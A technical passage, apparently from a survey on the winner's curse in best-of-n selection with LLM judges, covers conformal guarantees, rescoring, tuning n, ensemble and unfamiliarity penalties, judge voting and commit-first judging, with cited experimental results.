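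*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) extends this idea to many other selection rules. The method swaps each selected item with each labelled item in turn and reruns the selection rule after each swap. The labelled items that the rule selects in their new position form a reference set for that selected item, and their errors determine the width of the range. This gives a selection-conditional guarantee, which holds for the selected items and not only on average over all items.

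For a rule that keeps the highest scores, the reference set is easy to find. In the example with 1,000 winners, it is the labelled winners that score above the 51st-highest new winner. If the team has labelled 500 winners, about 25 of them qualify. That is enough for a 90% range, which needs at least 9, or a 95% range, which needs at least 19. If the team sent out only the top 10 of the 1,000, about 5 or 6 labelled winners would qualify, and the range would include every possible rating.

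The guarantee has two main conditions. The selection rule must not depend on the order of the labelled items, which score-based rules easily satisfy. The labelled items must also be exchangeable with each new item, given all the other new items. Winners for different, independently drawn prompts meet this condition.

The second condition rules out applying the top-score rule to labelled single outputs from many prompts, with the 16 outputs for a new prompt as the new items. The reference set would be the labelled outputs that score above the runner-up, about 59 out of 500. But the 16 new outputs share a prompt, and if it is a hard one, they are all likely to be worse than the labelled outputs. The method would be valid if all the labelled outputs answered that same prompt, which could suit a team that runs one fixed prompt many times, but not a general chatbot.

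### Limiting the share of wrong answers in a batch

A team may care less about a range for each winner than about how many wrong answers it releases. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), by Jin and Candès, describes a procedure that decides which items to release and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of released items that are wrong.

One version of the procedure for best-of-n starts with labelled winners and picks out the wrong ones. Each new winner gets a p-value, roughly the share of these wrong winners that score at least as high as it does. The team then chooses a limit q on the false discovery rate, finds the largest k for which at least k of the m new winners have p-values of at most qk/m, and releases the winners with p-values up to that cutoff.

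Suppose there are 200 new winners, q is 10% and the team has 99 wrong labelled winners. To release 40 of the new winners, the team needs 40 p-values of 2% or less. Because the formula counts the new item along with the labelled ones, a p-value that low means that at most one of the 99 wrong winners scored as high as the new item. With fewer than 49 wrong labelled winners, no p-value could be as low as 2%, so the team couldn't release exactly 40 however high the new winners scored.

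The wrong outputs used for comparison must also be winners of the same selection process. In the normal example with the bar at 2, the average best-of-16 winner scores 2.5. About 3% of random wrong outputs score that high, but about 40% of wrong winners do. If the team compared new winners with random wrong outputs, a typical wrong winner's score would look like strong evidence of quality, and the procedure could release a large share of wrong winners.

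The number of labels needed depends on how often winners are wrong. If 17% of winners are acceptable, as in the normal example, labeling 120 winners will turn up about 99 wrong ones. If 95% are acceptable, finding that many takes about 2,000 labels. In that case, though, the team could release more winners, which would raise the cutoff and reduce the number of wrong winners it needs.

The limit q applies to an average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. The limit also means little for a system that answers one prompt at a time. With a batch of one, a system that releases 10% of its answers would satisfy a 10% limit even if every released answer were wrong, because the share of wrong answers counts as zero whenever the system releases nothing. Jin and Ren make a similar point about prediction ranges, and their guarantee avoids the problem by conditioning on the selection.

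### Scoring the winner a second time

Each of these methods needs human labels for winners. Without these labels, a developer can still remove part of the curse by having the judge score the winner again in a fresh call.

An LLM judge often gives the same answer different scores on different calls. Its error consists of call noise, which changes with each call, and lasting bias, which stays the same. Both tend to raise the winner's score. Scoring the winner again draws new noise, which averages zero, but repeats the bias.

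For example, suppose that quality, lasting bias and call noise are independent and normal, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total error variance is then 1, as in the earlier tables. The winner of best-of-16 has an average first score of 2.50. Quality and bias account for three quarters of the variance in scores, so the winner's second score averages 1.87. Quality alone accounts for half, so the winner's true quality averages 1.25. The second call therefore removes half of the first score's overstatement of true quality.

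The effect on verdicts is similar. With a bar of 2, the judge accepts 73% of these winners on the first call and about 45% on the second, while only 17% are acceptable. The developer can see from the drop between calls how much of the acceptance rate was call noise, but can't see the remaining 28-point gap between 45% and 17%, which comes from a bias that every call shares.

When a winner is rescored, the second score has to replace the first. Averaging the two would keep half the noise that helped the answer win. The developer also shouldn't rescore several top answers and keep the highest second score, since that would be another round of selection.

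Researchers have also developed ways to compute a winner's confidence interval without discarding the first scores. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider options with noisy estimates, such as medical treatments or models on a leaderboard. They add a little randomness to the selection, so the option with the highest estimate usually wins but a close competitor sometimes does. Because they choose the random mechanism, they know each option's exact probability of winning for any given set of estimates, and they use those probabilities to correct the winner's interval.

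Bakshi and colleagues' method lets the developer decide how much selection quality to give up. With 16 answers, for instance, a setting can guarantee that the chosen answer's estimate is on average at most a tenth of a standard deviation below the highest one. In a simulation, an older method that also corrects for the particular winner selected gave intervals almost six times as long as theirs. Bakshi and colleagues assume that the estimates are at least approximately normal and that their noise level is known or can be estimated.

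For an LLM judge, each estimate could be an answer's average score over several calls. Five calls for each of 16 answers would take 80 calls and no human labels. But the interval is for the average score the judge would give the selected answer over unlimited calls, which is 1.87 in the example, not 1.25. A developer could get a narrow, statistically valid interval around 1.87 that excludes the answer's actual quality.

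Rescoring also fails if the judge's score doesn't vary. Many developers run their judges with the randomness turned off, so a second call would return 2.50 again, and the interval for the average score would shrink to a single point. The judge may still arbitrarily prefer one of two nearly identical wordings, but it would do so on every call, so the developer can only detect the preference by changing the input or getting a label from another source.

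## Ways to reduce the winner's curse

Labeling winners and scoring them a second time help a developer judge their quality more accurately, but the user still receives the same answer. The remedies below change which answer the system returns.

### Tuning how hard to select

If quality rises and then falls as n grows, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak from a set of outputs that each have a judge score and a reference score. It has four steps:

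1. Sort the outputs by judge score and give each a rank u between 0 and 1.
2. Take the formula for the winner's expected quality from the section on turning points, where q(u) is the average quality at rank u, and set its derivative with respect to n to zero. The peak is where ∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.
3. Replace the integral with a sum over the labelled outputs and search numerically for the n that makes it zero.
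4. Round n to the nearest whole number.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for outputs ranked below e^(−1/n), which is the 88th percentile at n = 8, and positive for those above. Increasing n slightly moves probability from the lower group to the upper one, and at the peak this shift no longer gains anything. For the ten-point judge in the earlier example, the equation gives n = 8.06, so HedgeTune would correctly choose best-of-8.

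HedgeTune's result depends on the labels of the top-ranked outputs, and there are few of these. In that example, 20 of 1,000 outputs scored 10, and 8 of them were correct. If 12 had been correct by chance, HedgeTune would have chosen best-of-10, which would have lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A set of 100 labelled outputs might contain only two that scored 10, and there is a 16% chance that both would be correct. The estimated curve would then never fall, and the developer would choose the largest n the budget allowed, far above the n where this judge's real curve peaks.

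The derivative is also zero at the bottom of a dip. In the reward-grokking example, where quality falls before it rises, the equation gives n = 4.1, but best-of-4 is the worst choice. A developer should therefore compare the quality at the solution with the quality at n = 1 and at the largest n available.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random but favors higher scores, as in Halder and Pehlevan's model. Each output's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the judge's scores have no effect, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. If the scores are ranks and λ is 20, an output at rank 0.99 is about six times as likely to be picked as one at rank 0.90. At λ = 5 it is only 1.6 times as likely. At the best λ, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality among the outputs the method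 might return.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on the faulty judge they built by reversing the top of a reward model's ranking. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They measured how often the chosen response's true score beat a random response's by at least 10%.

This comparison overstates the advantage of soft best-of-n, because ordinary best-of-n was run with n above the value where it performs best. In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and had them choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Soft best-of-n could match the best result of ordinary best-of-n and then changed little as n grew, which protects a developer who has set n too high. The ten-point judge behaves similarly. With a very large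 number of samples and λ around 9.5, soft best-of-n returns a correct answer about 78% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary best-of-8 and 40% for ordinary best-of-256.

In some of those runs, quality began to fall with the first extra sample, so the best setting was n = 1 or λ = 0, which ignores the judge. HedgeTune can detect such a judge but can't repair it. Even a well-tuned system keeps all the errors the judge makes at the chosen setting. The search for λ was also numerically unstable in Khalaf and colleagues' tests.

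The reference scores are the main cost. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive judge could supply them once, for calibration. The tuned n is then the point where selecting with the cheaper judge stops improving the stronger judge's scores, so the procedure misses any error the two judges share.

### Penalizing doubtful high scores

A system can also keep n large and lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Coste and colleagues did this by combining the scores of the five similar reward models from their overoptimization experiment. They tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

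Suppose one answer gets 10, 7, 7, 7 and 7 from the five models, and another gets 7.5 from all of them. The first has the higher average, 7.6, because one model overrated it. The lowest-score rule picks the second answer because the first answer's lowest score is 7. The variance rule also picks the second answer if it subtracts 0.5 times the variance, the multiple that worked best for Coste and colleagues, because this lowers the first answer's score to 6.9 and leaves the second's at 7.5.

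At 12,500 samples, the outputs chosen by ensembles were about 30% higher in true quality than those chosen by single models on average, and about 75% higher when the training labels were noisy. The lowest-score and variance rules never led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average. Part of the gain arises because the true quality of single models' choices had already declined by 12,500 samples, so a developer using best-of-16 should expect a smaller gain.

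An ensemble exposes an error only when its members disagree. If all five models learned from the same data that long answers are better, they will all overrate a long answer, and even the lowest of their five scores will be too high.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers instead, using a single reward model. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. The network predicts these well for answers like the ones it trained on and badly for unusual ones. Its squared prediction error therefore measures how unusual an answer is, and the system picks the answer with the highest value of

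score − λ × prediction error.

Training the network takes prompts and sampled answers but no labels. The method is called "caution" because it reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching states it can't predict.

Yu and colleagues tested it on answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to three sets of questions, with up to 512 samples per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K. BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning questions outside maths. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

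| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model worked best and prevented most of the fall in accuracy, though accuracy still dropped 1.5 points after its peak. On the two harder sets, it was better to use the penalty alone, returning the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on problems much harder than its training data. The results are stronger evidence for distrusting unusual answers than for any particular way of combining the penalty with a judge.

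In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000 responses. The answer also ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A wrong answer in the usual format and style would have looked familiar and kept its high score.

The method also depends on how its two parts are weighted. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 71% with no penalty and 81% with 80% of the weight on the penalty. A larger network that predicted the activations more accurately made a worse detector, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers. Because the method reads the judge's internal activations, it doesn't suit a judge that a developer can only reach through a company's interface. Such a developer could still apply Coste and colleagues' rules to the scores of several judges.

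### Asking more judges

A majority vote seems a natural way to correct one judge's errors. Iyengar works out when it makes selection worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call, and T_k and F_k the rates when the system takes the majority of k calls. The precision of accepted outputs depends on the ratio of the two rates, as the section on accept/reject judges explained. So with many samples per prompt, a vote of k calls has lower precision than one call exactly when

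F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

which means that voting multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

The effect of majority voting depends on how the judges' errors are spread over the answers. If 30% of judges accept each wrong answer, the majority of nine independent calls accepts only 10% of wrong answers. But suppose half of the wrong answers are each accepted by 80% of judges, and the other half by 10%. A single call then accepts 45% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 50%, because it always accepts the first half and never the second. If 95% of judges accept each correct answer, the large panel raises true accepts from 95% to 100%. False accepts grow by 11% and true accepts by 5%, so precision falls.

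Iyengar measured both effects with the eight LLM judges mentioned earlier, sending each call to one of them at random.

| Going from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false accepts | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Change in true accepts | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Prompts on which maximum precision fell | 61% | 14% or fewer |
| Change in correct answers returned | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points (n = 4), +3.3 (n = 16), +4.8 (n = 64) |

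On MATH-500, the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so adding more judge calls mostly repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, the judges disagreed about the wrong answers, so voting filtered out many of those answers.

Even on GPQA, nine judge calls weren't the best use of a fixed budget. When a judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best possible allocation, and always using one scored 2.6 points below. The best number of calls changed with the budget.

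A developer can check Iyengar's condition on a small labelled sample, but should do it prompt by prompt. On GPQA, the judges accepted both correct and wrong answers at different rates on easy and hard questions. Forecasts that used one average rate for each kind of answer predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the actual gains, while forecasts that used each question's own rates were within 0.2 points.

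Requiring unanimity is stricter than requiring a majority, but like other common voting rules, it can't reject a wrong answer that every judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou asked three judges from different model families to check answers to GSM8K problems by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers, but they accepted 44%. After Zhou trained Qwen3-4B against its own verdicts, the figure rose to 55%.

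### Making the judge answer first

The judges in that experiment read the question and a proposed answer, then gave a verdict. Zhou argues that the proposed answer anchors the judge, so the judge rates how plausible that answer looks. The remedy is to have the judge write its own answer first and accept the proposed one only if the two match.

Zhou tested making the judge commit to an answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The test used wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had produced after training against its own verdicts, with the same model as judge. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to commit first. It could see the proposed answer both times, so hiding the answer wasn't necessary. Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly, accepting 3.5% of the wrong answers when it had to commit first.

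A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its limit is about 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so it can't have been working independently.

These GSM8K figures come from favorable conditions. Zhou turned off the generator's step-by-step reasoning, so it got only about 20% of the problems right, while the same model acting as the judge got 93%. A developer in that position would do better to return the judge's own answer. Commit-first judging makes more sense when the user needs the generator's full text, such as a worked solution, and the final answer only serves to check it.

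In best-of-n selection, having the judge commit to one answer per prompt takes less compute than having it solve the problem afresh for each candidate, and it limits the errors that selection adds. Suppose the generator always gives the same wrong answer to a hard problem, and the judge reaches that answer 7% of the time. If the judge solves the problem once and compares all sixteen candidates with its answer, a wrong answer gets through 7% of the time. If it solves the problem afresh for each candidate, it has sixteen chances to make the mistake, and a wrong answer gets through 69% of the time.

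The code experiment from the section on LLM judges as selectors is a more relevant test. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, committing first cut the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the test pass rate on best-of-16 winners from 0.378 to 0.227 (the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.064 to 0.237). On single programs the gap fell to zero, so a developer who tested only single outputs would have concluded that the problem was gone. But a judge with no gap on single programs can still accept some that fail the tests, and selection makes those more likely to be chosen.

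With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of the programs it wrote were wrong, so comparing a candidate with them gave it worse information than reading the candidate alone. All larger judges benefited, with little further improvement beyond 8 billion parameters.

Zhou's bound also requires an answer that the system can match exactly, such as a number. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge comparing programs still has to decide whether they are equivalent. Essays and advice have no single answer for the judge to commit to. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a scoring guide or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

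### Letting the judge override only with evidence

The remedies so far use the judge's score or verdict to make the final choice. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) instead default to the answer that most of the sampled outputs give, and restrict when the judge can replace it.

For questions with retrieved documents, the judge's favorite replaces the default only if it appears word for word in the documents and the default doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a third answer, which the model works out separately, if that answer appears. In all other cases the default stands. The judge can therefore do harm only by preferring a wrong answer that is in the documents when the correct default is not.

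Zhang and colleagues settled on the rule before testing it once on 30 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. A 3-billion-parameter model gave four answers to each question, and DeepSeek-R1-7B was the judge. The judge's favorite was right on 3 questions, the first sampled answer on 4, the majority answer on 6 and the restricted rule on 8. The rule chose the majority answer on 22 questions, the judge's favorite on 4 and the third answer on 4. It never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

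The rule beat the majority answer by two questions out of 30, which is weak evidence because chance would easily produce that difference (p = 0.5). The gains were smaller in the larger runs. On 300 HotpotQA questions, the rule got 17.3% right, the judge 15.7% and the majority 15.3%. On 500 GSM8K problems, the rule got 58.2% right, the judge 56.8% and the majority 55.8%, and the rule's lead over the judge was within the range of chance.

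Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement entirely to limiting what the judge may overrule, but the rule also uses the separately recomputed answer, which requires a second model call. Four of its eight overrides in the small test used that answer. In the GSM8K runs, regardless of the judge's preference, the rule returned the recomputed answer, or the majority answer if the recomputation gave nothing usable. The GSM8K gain is therefore better evidence for recomputing answers than for restricting judges.

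The evidence check rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents and accepts wrong ones that happen to appear there. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some wrong answer appears in the documents, although the rule limits the effect by considering only the judge's favorite.

Defaulting to the majority answer also limits accuracy on hard problems. On Iyengar's set of 128 maths problems, the majority answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct is correct about 43% of the time however many samples the model generates, but with enough samples, at least one is correct on 98% of the problems. A rule that rarely departs from the majority answer gives up most of that possible improvement. It suits tasks where the majority is usually right and wrongly overriding it does a lot of harm.

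### Which errors each remedy reaches

The last section divided a judge's error into call noise and lasting bias. With several judges, lasting bias has one part that is particular to each judge and another that they all share.

The normal model shows roughly how much each source of error matters. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, call noise 0.5, each judge's own bias 0.25 and the shared blind spot 0.25, all independent. The table gives the results for best-of-16.

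| Judging method | Winner's average quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One call to one judge | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of very many calls to one judge | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Average of very many judges | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Perfect judge | 1.77 | 0 |

In this model, more calls and more judges both help, but together they can achieve at most two-thirds of the possible improvement over a single call. Averaging is also less reliable in practice than in the model, because accept/reject votes can amplify a shared error, as they did on MATH-500.

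| Remedy | Call noise | One judge's lasting bias | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning n or λ | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, if the reference labels come from outside the judges |
| Lowest score or variance penalty across judges | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Little effect | Reduces it on unusual answers | Reduces them on unusual answers |
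| Repeated calls to one judge | Reduces it | No effect, or makes it worse | No effect, or makes them worse |
| Vote among different judges | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect, or makes them worse |
| Judge commits to its own answer first | Little effect | Reduces it if the judge can solve the task | Reduces shared anchoring, but not shared mistakes in solving |
| Override only with evidence | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Reduces them where the documents settle the question |

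A developer can cheaply estimate call noise and a judge's own bias before choosing a remedy. Scoring the same answers twice with one judge shows the call noise. Scoring them with a judge from a different company shows how much of the remaining error is particular to one judge, though agreement between the two could mean that both are right or that they share the same error. Side-by-side comparisons, which broke most of GPT-5's ties, can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but they don't remove the judge's preferences.

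Developers can detect errors that all the judges miss only by comparing the judges' verdicts with reference labels from another source, ideally labels for the winning outputs. If every judge accepts a winner that is labeled wrong, adding another similar judge is unlikely to help, and the developer needs to use an outside check or choose from fewer outputs.
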